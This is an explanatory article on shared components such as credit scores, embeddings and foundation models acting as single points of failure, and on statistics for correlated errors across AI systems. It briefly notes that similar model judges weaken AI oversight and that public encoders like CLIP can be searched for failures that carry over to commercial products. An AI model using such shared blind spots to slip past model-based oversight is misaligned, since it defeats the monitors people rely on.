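# Shared intermediate representations as single points of failure across many AI systems

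## What is a shared intermediate representation, and when is it a single point of failure?

Many AI systems work from something that another party has computed or collected, such as a credit score, a pretrained language model or a library of documents to search, instead of from raw data. An intermediate representation, in this broad sense, is whatever stands between the raw data and the system that makes a decision. When several otherwise separate systems depend on the same one, it is a *shared component*, and the systems that take it as input or build on it are *downstream systems*. The shared component is a *single point of failure* if its failure alone would make every downstream system fail.

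In consumer credit, the shared intermediate representation is the credit score. Banks and card companies send a credit bureau records of who paid what and when. The bureau summarizes the records as attributes, such as whether a person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card, and a scoring formula turns the attributes into one number. Lenders buy this score and apply their own rules to it. If two banks rely on the same score without going back to the payment records, a mistake in the score affects both, even though they can reach different decisions about the same applicant and so appear to judge independently. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), Equifax collects data on most adult Americans and sells reports to businesses that decide on loans, jobs and housing.

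### Four kinds of shared component, and one further up

A credit score is a *derived score*, a number that one party computes about a person or item and other parties use in their decisions.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for a text, an image or some other item. Similar items get similar lists, so a program can measure how alike two items are by the distance between their embeddings. Photo apps that find pictures of dogs when someone types "dog" generally work this way. The model that turns an item into its embedding is the *encoder*. Suppose a company runs all its customer emails through one encoder and feeds the embeddings to a search tool, a spam filter and a program that routes complaints. If the encoder gives "please cancel my order" and "please don't cancel my order" nearly the same embedding, all three programs will have trouble telling them apart, however good they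 are otherwise.

A *foundation model* is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The chat window on a bank's website and a homework helper on a phone can run on the same language model with different instructions. A *retrieval corpus* is the collection of documents that a system searches before it answers. If assistants from two rival companies both search Wikipedia, they can repeat the same wrong date.

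Strictly speaking, only scores and embeddings are representations. A foundation model produces them, and a corpus supplies text. But foundation models and corpora are also upstream of many systems at once, and that position creates the risk.

Companies can also share training data, which is one step further upstream. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point to ImageNet, a large image dataset that has supported thousands of computer vision researchers. Two companies that each train their own encoder on such a dataset share no model or supplier, but their encoders may still learn from the same mislabeled pictures. These errors are harder to fix than errors in a bureau's scoring code, where a fix corrects the next score, because correcting a training set doesn't change the models already trained on it until their developers retrain them.

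### Outages and silent errors

A shared component can fail by stopping, or by carrying on with wrong output.

An AI outage is easy to notice, but its cause can be hard to identify. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down. Walker (2026) reported this on Axios in *Widespread AI outage underway*, less than an hour after OpenAI's trouble began, and noted that outages are common but that all three at once is unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis compute center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Public information at the time did not settle whether the three outages had a common cause or merely coincided.

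Equifax had a silent failure of this kind in 2022. The CFPB found in a January 2025 consent order that on 17 March 2022 the company had put test code into a live scoring server. The code calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one, and scoring formulas such as FICO's then ran as usual on the wrong attributes. By Equifax's analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes directly, so scores that other companies computed from them may have been wrong too. The error lasted until 8 April, and thousands of people may have received worse credit terms because of it. The wrong scores looked ordinary, so a lender could not detect the error from the score itself.

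Equifax was a single point of failure here for lenders that didn't also buy a score from another bureau, because they had no second score to compare. The size of the error matters too, since a drop of 10 points changes the decision only for people near a cutoff.

An outage affects only the systems that call the shared component live. A firm that has downloaded a copy of an encoder keeps running when the supplier's servers go down, but its copy has whatever errors the original had.

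### Five systems, each wrong on 10% of cases

Five systems that are each wrong on 10% of cases illustrate how much sharing can matter. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong on the same case is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000.

Now give them a shared component that errs on 5% of cases, and assume that whenever it errs, all five systems err too. On the other 95% of cases each system can still go wrong through its own part, with some probability $q$. To keep each system's total at 10%, $q$ has to satisfy

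$$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$$

which gives $q \approx 5.26\%$. All five now fail together with probability

$$0.05 + 0.95q^5 \approx 0.0500004$$

All five systems fail together in about 5% of cases, roughly 5,000 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The shared component causes nearly all of these joint failures. Separate errors that coincide in all five systems add only about 4 cases in 10 million.

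Adding more systems that share the component does not reduce the *all-fail rate*, the share of cases on which every system fails. With ten such systems it stays at 5%, while with ten independent systems it drops to 1 in 10 billion. The shared component also limits how much voting helps. A majority vote among the five systems that share it is wrong on about 5.1% of cases, compared with about 0.9% among the five independent systems.

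Reliability engineers have long split failures in the same way. A risk handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes the beta factor model, in which a component's total failure probability $Q_t$ has an individual part and a common part that takes out the whole group:

$$Q_t = (1-\beta)Q_t + \beta Q_t$$

In the five-system example, $\beta$ is one half because half of each system's errors come from the shared component. If one system is wrong on a case, the chance that the other four are also wrong is about 50%, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. The beta factor model does not include outcomes between one failure and five, such as three systems failing together. The NRC's own plant models use a finer version that gives each number of joint failures its own probability.

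Someone who tests the systems one at a time cannot see any of this. Each system makes about 1,000 errors on 10,000 cases, with or without the shared component. The difference appears only when the tester compares the errors case by case. All five systems fail on about 500 of the same cases with the shared component, and most likely on none without it. This comparison requires a common set of test cases and access to every supplier's results, which an individual supplier may well not have. Kathleen Creel, who worked on an audit of commercial models described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), said that providers "may not be aware that their systems are all failing the same people".

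The example depends heavily on the assumption that every error in the shared component gets through. Suppose instead that each system has a second source of information and catches half of the component's errors, independently of the others. All five then fail together on about 1 case in 500, which is 25 times less often than before but still hundreds of times more often than independent systems would. Being a single point of failure is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends as much on what else the downstream systems can consult as on the component itself.

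### Terms that are easy to confuse

"Single point of failure" describes an arrangement that exists even when nothing has failed, while a *common-cause failure* is an event. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the latter as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its failure database also counts components with defects that would have made them fail if needed.

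A single point of failure and correlated failures can each occur without the other. For a lender with no second source of credit scores, Equifax's scoring server was already a single point of failure on 16 March 2022, the day before the faulty code went live. Conversely, according to the NRC handbook, the packing failed in 1998 in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The pumps were separate machines, but they had similar parts inside. Language models may behave somewhat like those pumps. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company.

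*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines *algorithmic monoculture* as the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widen the term to include similar systems that share components such as training data. The opposite state, in which different decisions come from different algorithms, is *polyculture*. *Outcome homogenization* is a pattern in results, in which the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than some baseline predicts. Bommasani and colleagues measure it by dividing the observed all-fail rate by the rate that independence would give. This ratio is 5,000 in the five-system example. Usage is not settled, and Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applies "monoculture" to outputs that agree strikingly often, whatever produced them.

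Shared components and homogeneous outcomes can each occur without the other. Human hiring managers with the same prejudices can reject the same applicants everywhere without any algorithm, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested whether a shared foundation model homogenizes outcomes, the results were mixed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a monoculture in which rejection by one firm does not lead to rejection by the next. Several firms use a single ranking and hire in turn, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left. The first firm rejects the second-ranked candidate, but the second firm hires them.

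*Market concentration* is a separate concept, the share of a market that a few suppliers hold. A dominant vendor of hiring software could build a different model for each client, which would be concentration without monoculture. The best example of the reverse, monoculture without concentration, is a real crop, which is also part of the reason the word "monoculture" has negative connotations.

"Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop. It became common in writing on computer security, and critics of screening algorithms later adopted it. In 1970 American farmers could choose among many brands of hybrid corn, but most of the seed had the same Texas male-sterile cytoplasm (the part of a plant cell outside the nucleus). That spring the scientist Art Hooker warned that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", in a statement reprinted in AgWeb's *When the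 Corn Died*. A new race of the leaf blight fungus attacked corn with that cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop and $1.0 billion. Curry (2022), in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*, recounts the activist Pat Mooney's later argument that the many brand names had hidden this uniformity. A farmer who bought two brands to spread the risk would probably have got seed with the same weakness from both.

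Hedden and Raghavan warn against using this crop analogy to settle the question for algorithms. Their warning is reasonable, because nobody gets the food when blight destroys a crop, but a job that one applicant misses usually goes to another.

### Why developers share anyway

The seed companies chose male sterility because it made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. According to Curry, it had no other advantage. Cost is also a major reason for sharing datasets and models in AI, because sharing spreads the expense over everyone who uses them.

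Unlike the corn, a shared AI component is often better than what its users could make themselves. Google's language model BERT, for example, improved results across the field of language processing, as Bommasani and colleagues note. In the five-system example, suppose the private component each developer could build had an error rate of 15%, against 5% for the shared one. With private components, each system would be wrong on about 19% of cases instead of 10%, but all five would fail together on fewer than 1 in 3,000. Sharing is therefore better for a person who deals with just one of the systems, but worse for a person who needs at least one of the five to get it right. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that firms that all adopt the same, more accurate ranking can end up with worse decisions overall, so even the gain in average quality is not guaranteed.

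A shared representation can also be easier to repair, because the fix is made in one place. Equifax corrected its code once, and every buyer's new scores came from the corrected code. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about discrimination, which may be easier to find and remove when hiring outcomes trace back to one ranking than when they result from many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. The corn crop also had a single remedy, which was for seed producers to go back to removing the tassels by hand. The epidemic lasted one year, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). It helped that dying corn is easier to notice than a credit score that is 10 points too low.

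## How can one tell whether systems fail together more than chance would predict?

Comparing errors case by case shows how often systems fail together, but not whether they do so more than chance would predict. Two independent systems that are each wrong half the time will both be wrong on about a quarter of cases. To call a joint failure rate high, an analyst needs a *null model*, which is an assumption about how often independent systems would fail together or agree. More than one null model is reasonable, and choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion.

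### The homogenization ratio

The homogenization ratio of Bommasani and colleagues uses the simplest null model, in which each system fails at its own overall rate regardless of the case. For $N$ systems with failure rates $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the ratio is

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } N \text{ systems fail})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_N}$$

One measure divides the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. A value of 1 means that they all fail together as often as independence predicts, and a value above 1 means that they do so more often. A value of 0 means that everyone gets at least one good result. A failure can be a wrong answer or, in hiring, where there may be no correct answer, a rejection. Dividing by the expected rate accounts for accuracy, since inaccurate systems will often all fail the same person even if their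 failures are independent.

The maximum value of the ratio $H$ depends on the number of systems and how often each one fails, because all the systems cannot fail together more often than the best of them fails alone. For two systems that each fail half the time, $H$ cannot exceed 2. For five systems that each fail on 10% of cases, it can reach 10,000. A ratio of 2 therefore means complete overlap in the first example but only a tiny excess over chance in the second, so it makes sense to report the all-fail rate alongside the ratio.

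Analysts often can't track individuals across decision-makers, because of privacy rules or because the systems serve different places. Bommasani and colleagues therefore have a group version of the measure, which multiplies the systems' failure rates within each group and then averages over groups. Suppose two systems each fail 5% of a majority group that makes up 80% of people, and 30% of everyone else. Each system fails 10% of people overall, so the denominator, which is the product of the overall failure rates, is 1%. The average over groups is $0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2 = 2\%$, so the ratio is 2. For the worst-off group alone, the ratio is 9.

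### Agreement on wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests carry more information, because two models can be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models pick the same option when both are wrong:

$$q = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

One chance baseline assumes that when two models both answer a question wrong, each picks at random among the wrong options. They would then pick the same wrong answer at a rate of 1/3 on questions with four options and 0.127 on a harder set where most questions have ten. Nearly all the pairs of models tested agreed more often than this.

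Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because test writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Suppose 80% of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both miss it will agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$, about twice the 1/3 expected from random choice.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) take the baseline for each pair of their 38 models from the other 36, estimating how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. This adjusts for tempting wrong options. But if an option is tempting because all 38 models learned from the same mistaken web pages, the adjustment removes that shared error too.

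Tieman and Markou also split shared error into two factors: how often both models miss a question that at least one of them misses, and how often their answers match when both are wrong. The split is useful because the factors matter to different people. A rejected applicant cares only that every system failed. Someone who compares several models' answers would much rather they failed in different ways, because disagreement signals an error.

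*CAPA*, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, covers right and wrong answers in one number. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it to study models that supervise other models. They started from an older measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent, $a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$ for accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. Correcting for chance matters because two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of cases, so raw agreement makes any two good models look alike. But error consistency treats two models as a perfect match if they are always wrong, even when they give different wrong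 answers.

CAPA keeps the same fraction and changes both ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities over the options:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ is the probability the first model gives to option $o$. Expected agreement becomes

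$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + w\,(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $w$ is the chance that two random picks among the wrong options coincide, averaged over the questions (1/3 if every question has four options). CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would. If one model favors option A by 51 to 49 and another favors B by 51 to 49, CAPA treats them as agreeing about half the time, while a comparison of their top answers would put them at opposite poles. The null model still spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so tempting options inflate CAPA as well.

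### Error correlation and the effective number of systems

The ordinary correlation between two systems' errors is

$$r = \frac{p_{12} - f_1 f_2}{\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}}$$

where $p_{12}$ is the rate at which both fail. For any two of the five systems in the earlier example, which each err on 10% of cases and share a component that errs on 5%, $r$ is about 0.47.

A correlation is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it into an *effective number of systems*: the number of fully independent systems that would carry as much information. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a short derivation. Take $N$ systems that each fail at rate $f$, with the same correlation $r$ between every pair. The share of them that fail on a case has variance

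$$\frac{f(1-f)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)r\bigr]$$

For $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent systems the variance would be $f(1-f)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

Ten systems with $r = 0.68$ are equivalent to $10/7.12$, or about 1.4, independent systems. Adding more barely helps, since a hundred are equivalent to 1.46 and the upper limit is $1/r$, or about 1.47. The five systems from the earlier example are equivalent to about 1.7 independent systems.

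Ignoring correlation between errors can produce false confidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model "judges", each of which picks the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of 100 response pairs from one category of their data and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. They found a significant preference in 79% of panels when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each response pair once.

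The effective number describes how much an average of the systems' results would vary. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their data, three leading commercial models had an effective number of only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven models with an effective number of 3.8.

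Pairwise correlations don't determine the all-fail rate. For example, three systems might each fail half the time across four equally common kinds of case. On one kind all three fail, and on each of the others a different system fails alone. Any two systems then fail together on a quarter of cases, as they would if failures were independent, so every pairwise correlation is 0 and the effective number is 3. Yet the all-fail rate is 25%, twice the 12.5% expected under independence. If every failure and success is swapped, the correlations are still 0, but the three systems never all fail. Hossain and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges. The measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

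### Two independent models that seem to depend on each other

All these measures can indicate dependence where there is none. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models that share nothing are each right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones. Both are 80% accurate, so the simple baseline predicts that they agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions and fail together on $0.2^2 = 4\%$.

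They agree on 90.5% of the easy questions and fail together on 0.25%. On the hard questions, they agree on 54.5% and fail together on 12.25%. Averaging the two halves gives 72.5% agreement and 6.25% joint failure.

| Measure | Simple baseline | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 68% | 72.5% |
| Joint failure | 4% | 6.25% |
| Homogenization ratio | 1 | 1.56 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.14 |
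| CAPA (two-option questions, top answers only) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Effective number of systems | 2 | 1.75 |

The distortion gets worse with more models. Ten such models that share nothing would have a homogenization ratio of about 135 and an effective number of 4.4.

Software engineers worked out the general rule in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written programs would not fail on the same inputs. Write $\theta(x)$ for the probability that an independently built program fails on input $x$. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain, two such programs fail independently on any given input, but over all inputs

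$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term, 0.04 in the example above, is the simple baseline, and the second, 0.0225, is the variance of difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that independently built programs fail independently only if essentially every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. The second term can be far larger than the first. In a small invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the simple baseline.

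Joint failures can also be rarer than the baseline. This can happen when two teams use such different methods that the inputs one finds hard are easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative.

The formula also fits the earlier five systems, which did share a component. Treating the 5% of cases where the component errs as "impossible" ($\theta = 1$) and the rest as "easy" ($\theta \approx 0.053$) gives the right joint failure rate for every pair. In a table of right and wrong answers, a faulty shared component therefore looks the same as a set of hard cases. The difference hardly matters to an applicant whom every lender turns down by mistake, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to replace the component, because a new one will not help if the cases are hard for every system.

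### What happens when the null model includes difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested how much this matters for real language models. Their null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyze exams. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$, and each question $i$ a number $d_i$ for how easy it is and a number $a_i$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. (Here $\theta$ stands for ability, not for the failure probability of the previous formula.) The probability that model $j$ gets question $i$ right is

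$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Given these quantities, the models answer independently. The researchers fit the numbers to the data, subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, and correlate what is left over between pairs of models. A clearly positive correlation means that two models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would lead one to expect.

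They compared four null models on two public leaderboards. The null models were the one from Kim and colleagues, the one from Goel and colleagues, an item-response model that treats all questions as equally difficult, and the full model. Stanford's HELM leaderboard has 72 AI models, many of them commercial, and 14,042 questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has 451 mostly open-weight AI models (ones anyone can download) and 11,994 harder questions.

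The correlations were strongly positive under all three null models that left out difficulty. They shrank greatly when difficulty was included, and some became slightly negative. The change was similar whether the researchers scored whole questions or each answer option separately.

The earlier findings may still largely hold, because the null model estimates question difficulty from the same models it is used to test. Jo and coauthors demonstrate the problem with a further experiment. They trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analyzed the forests alone, the excess correlation among them was almost zero. It emerged only when they added other kinds of model to the analysis, although the forests' answers had not changed. OpenAI's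 models on HELM were likewise uncorrelated when analyzed alone but correlated when analyzed with the rest of the leaderboard.

If every model in a group misses the same question, the null model treats the question as very hard, because nothing in the data suggests that any model could have answered it correctly. Only a model with different weaknesses can show that the question was hard just for that group. Homogeneity is therefore harder to detect in more homogeneous groups. For example, if five lenders' models all relied on the same wrong credit score, their shared errors would look as if the applicants were hard to assess.

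Jo and coauthors also prove a bound on how far the null model's hidden quantities, such as difficulties and abilities, can shift while its predictions barely change. Let $h$ measure how much the questions and models vary along the direction in which they vary least. If a nearby version of the null model makes predictions within $\varepsilon$ of the best fit, its hidden quantities are within $C\varepsilon/\sqrt{h}$ of values that reproduce the best fit exactly, where $C$ is a constant. When the models are nearly alike, $h$ is close to zero and the bound is loose, so very different estimates of which questions are hard can fit the data about equally well.

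### A rich enough null model explains everything

A null model can account for more than difficulty. It could let some systems be good at mathematics and others at law, then allow for differences within mathematics, and so on. Jo and coauthors prove that this has no natural stopping point, because for any pattern of joint failure, some null model exists under which the systems are independent. The proof is almost trivial. They sort the cases by which systems got them right, which gives at most $2^m$ types for $m$ systems. For each type, they set each system's probability of success to 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The predictions are then perfect, so there are no prediction errors left to correlate.

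The same thing happens in real data well before that extreme. As models were given more separate abilities, up to 64, the leftover correlations moved closer to zero on both leaderboards.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 small models repeatedly gave rough numerical estimates. Even though repeated answers came from the same model, their errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032) when measured against that model's average error on the question in that run. But the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Averaging many answers from one model removes the random scatter but leaves the shared error.

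Statistics cannot determine the null model, so the analyst has to judge what should count as expected. Jo and coauthors advise choosing the model based on theory, not on how well it fits. An analyst should decide in advance whether agreement due to ability, difficulty or common training is background or the subject of study. They also recommend choosing a varied set of models and questions and justifying the choice. The analyst should then repeat the analysis under every reasonable null model. The conclusion is defensible if the results hold up; otherwise, the analyst should find out why they don't.

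The researchers follow their own advice and give each model two abilities instead of one. On HELM, the models fall along a single line that closely tracks overall accuracy. This could mean that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are too alike for the data to show any dependence. The researchers say they cannot tell which.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models form two distinct clusters that do not line up well with accuracy. The clusters seem to reflect who contributed each model, which family it belongs to and how it was developed. The models' scores on different types of question do not support specialization by subject as an explanation. Jo and coauthors conclude that some monoculture exists there, since a null model that accounted for common origin would also account for the monoculture they were looking for. The match between clusters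 and origins rests mainly on inspecting plots, so it is suggestive evidence and does not measure how much the models share.

### Taking difficulty from somewhere else

Another option is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does this with questions that had each been answered by 100 people, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another, and measures difficulty by how much the people disagreed. On the main dataset, nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation dropped to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near 0.39.

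The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72% of questions, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns. Question difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap when Kohli divided the questions into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels.

This finding is compatible with that of Jo and coauthors, though it looks like the opposite. If people find a question easy and every model gets it wrong, it counts as a shared failure when difficulty is measured by human disagreement, but as a hard question when difficulty is inferred from the models. Kohli's use of human disagreement seems more relevant to shared blind spots, although it will miss questions that are hard for any machine for reasons unrelated to common training.

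Hossain and colleagues used weaker open-weight models to measure question difficulty, then adjusted the error correlations among six leading commercial models for it. The average correlation barely changed on one dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The first result is weak evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the correlations, because the two groups' errors correlated at only 0.07 on that dataset. The weaker models' errors were such poor predictors of the stronger models' errors that adjusting for them could not have changed much.

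### Measuring diversity with an embedding

The methods described so far require answers that are right or wrong. For essays, advice or computer code, researchers commonly convert each output into an embedding and treat outputs with close embeddings as similar. The result then depends on which differences the encoder captures. If the encoder is barely sensitive to the word "don't", like the one in the earlier customer-email example, two systems that give opposite answers will count as agreeing. And if the outputs share a flaw that the encoder does not capture, they can look diverse despite having that flaw in common.

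The result can depend on how the systems' outputs are represented. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analyzed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. After the release of ChatGPT, submissions to the same contest became more alike as measured by weighted counts of the words and symbols in the code, but their similarity did not change significantly when measured with an embedding model for code. Burtch concludes that AI tools are standardizing how contestants write their programs but not how they solve the problems.

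That is plausible, and Burtch checked the instruments on artificial programs that combined five modeling approaches with five ways of naming variables. The embedding model grouped the programs by approach, while the word counts grouped them by variable names. But the check covers only differences of that kind. If contestants had all started copying the same subtle mistake in how they split their data, the embeddings might well have missed it.

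Tieman and Markou tested more directly whether models whose responses have more distant embeddings share fewer mistakes. They collected their 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between models by embeddings and by file compression. By the compression measure, two responses are close if one helps to compress the other, which happens when they share patterns of wording and structure. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Models that were further apart by compression shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. With compression distance held constant, greater embedding distance did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. A team that picks models because their answers have very different embeddings may therefore get no extra protection against shared mistakes.

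## What does an error in a shared embedding do to the systems built on it?

In the earlier customer-email example, an email asking to cancel an order and one asking not to cancel it get nearly the same embedding. If the two embeddings were identical, improving the programs that receive them would not help, because nothing in their input would distinguish the two emails.

Write $e$ for the encoder and $g_j$ for downstream system $j$, which receives only the embedding, so that its output on an input $x$ is $g_j(e(x))$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

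$$e(x) = e(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g_j(e(x)) = g_j(e(x')) \quad \text{for every } j$$

If the two inputs need different answers, every system gets at least one of them wrong. Answering at random doesn't help, because a system's chances of being right on each input still add up to at most 1.

This doesn't yet mean that all the systems fail on the same input. One program could treat both emails as cancellations, and another could treat neither as one. But good systems will tend to make the same choice. Suppose that 90% of the customers whose emails get a certain embedding want to cancel. For any embedding $z$, the lowest error rate that a system can reach is

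$$1 - \max_y \Pr(y \mid z)$$

where $y$ ranges over the possible right answers. Here it is 10%, and a system reaches it only by treating all of these emails as cancellations. Every system that does as well as possible is therefore wrong about the same 10% of customers. Improving the downstream systems makes their remaining errors overlap more.

Exact collisions are rare, so researchers usually look for embeddings that are very close. The common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Unlike identical embeddings, close ones can still be told apart by a system that uses them. For example, if one of two lists of 1,000 ones has a single entry changed to −1, their cosine similarity is 0.998, but a program that reads that entry will always tell them apart. Whether real systems pick up such small differences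 has to be tested.

When an encoder gives two different inputs the same embedding, a system built on it can still tell them apart if it has a second source of information that distinguishes them, such as the original text or another encoder's embedding. Retraining the encoder can also separate the two inputs, though it may give other inputs matching embeddings.

### Sentence pairs that CLIP confuses

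Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that places pictures and captions in the same space, so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. Many image generators have used CLIP's text encoder to process requests, and many systems that answer questions about pictures have used its image encoder.

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP placed close together and a second text encoder placed further apart. GPT-4 then sorted the pairs into 14 general kinds of failure, including negation, quantity and spatial position, and wrote new examples of each. For example, CLIP barely separated "a table with a few cups" from "a table with many cups".

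The researchers tested image generators on 100 of the new pairs and 100 baseline pairs, which came from the same steps but started from random sentences. Each pair went to one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1). Two of the researchers labeled the images without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the new pairs and 20.5% of the baseline pairs. Video and 3D generators made similar mistakes. For example, a video generator showed a wind turbine turning when the prompt described one at rest.

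Each pair went to only one generator, so the 80% is not the rate at which all the generators fail on the same pair. The only evidence that one sentence misleads several generators at once is a set of selected examples.

The experiment also doesn't establish that CLIP was the cause, since negation and quantity might be hard for any image generator. Tong and colleagues partly tested this with 27 inputs from their own figures, which had already caused errors in systems built on CLIP. About 71% of them also caused errors in DeepFloyd, which uses a text encoder called T5, and 69% did so in DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. The researchers suspect that the shared failures come from blind spots in the data that encoders learn from, and encoders that learn from similar data may end up alike. But when they repeated the search on T5, they found some failures specific to it. For example, ambiguous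 pronouns caused errors in DeepFloyd but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP.

The search needed only the encoder, which anyone can download, and never ran an image generator. The sentences it found still caused errors in commercial products. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar search that used pictures CLIP confuses to write 800 test questions for models that may share the confusion. Testers can use a public encoder to find weaknesses in products they can't inspect, and so can anyone who wants to exploit those weaknesses.

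According to Tong and colleagues, repairing CLIP would not be enough, because developers would also have to retrain most downstream systems on the new embeddings. Lenders could use Equifax's corrected credit scores immediately because a score means the same thing after a correction, but the numbers in an embedding have no such fixed meaning.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. They looked for pairs of pictures with a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example whether a dog is facing left or right. A model scores on a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures.

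People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and most of the models scored below that. Only Google's Gemini, with 40.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V, with 38.7%, scored higher.

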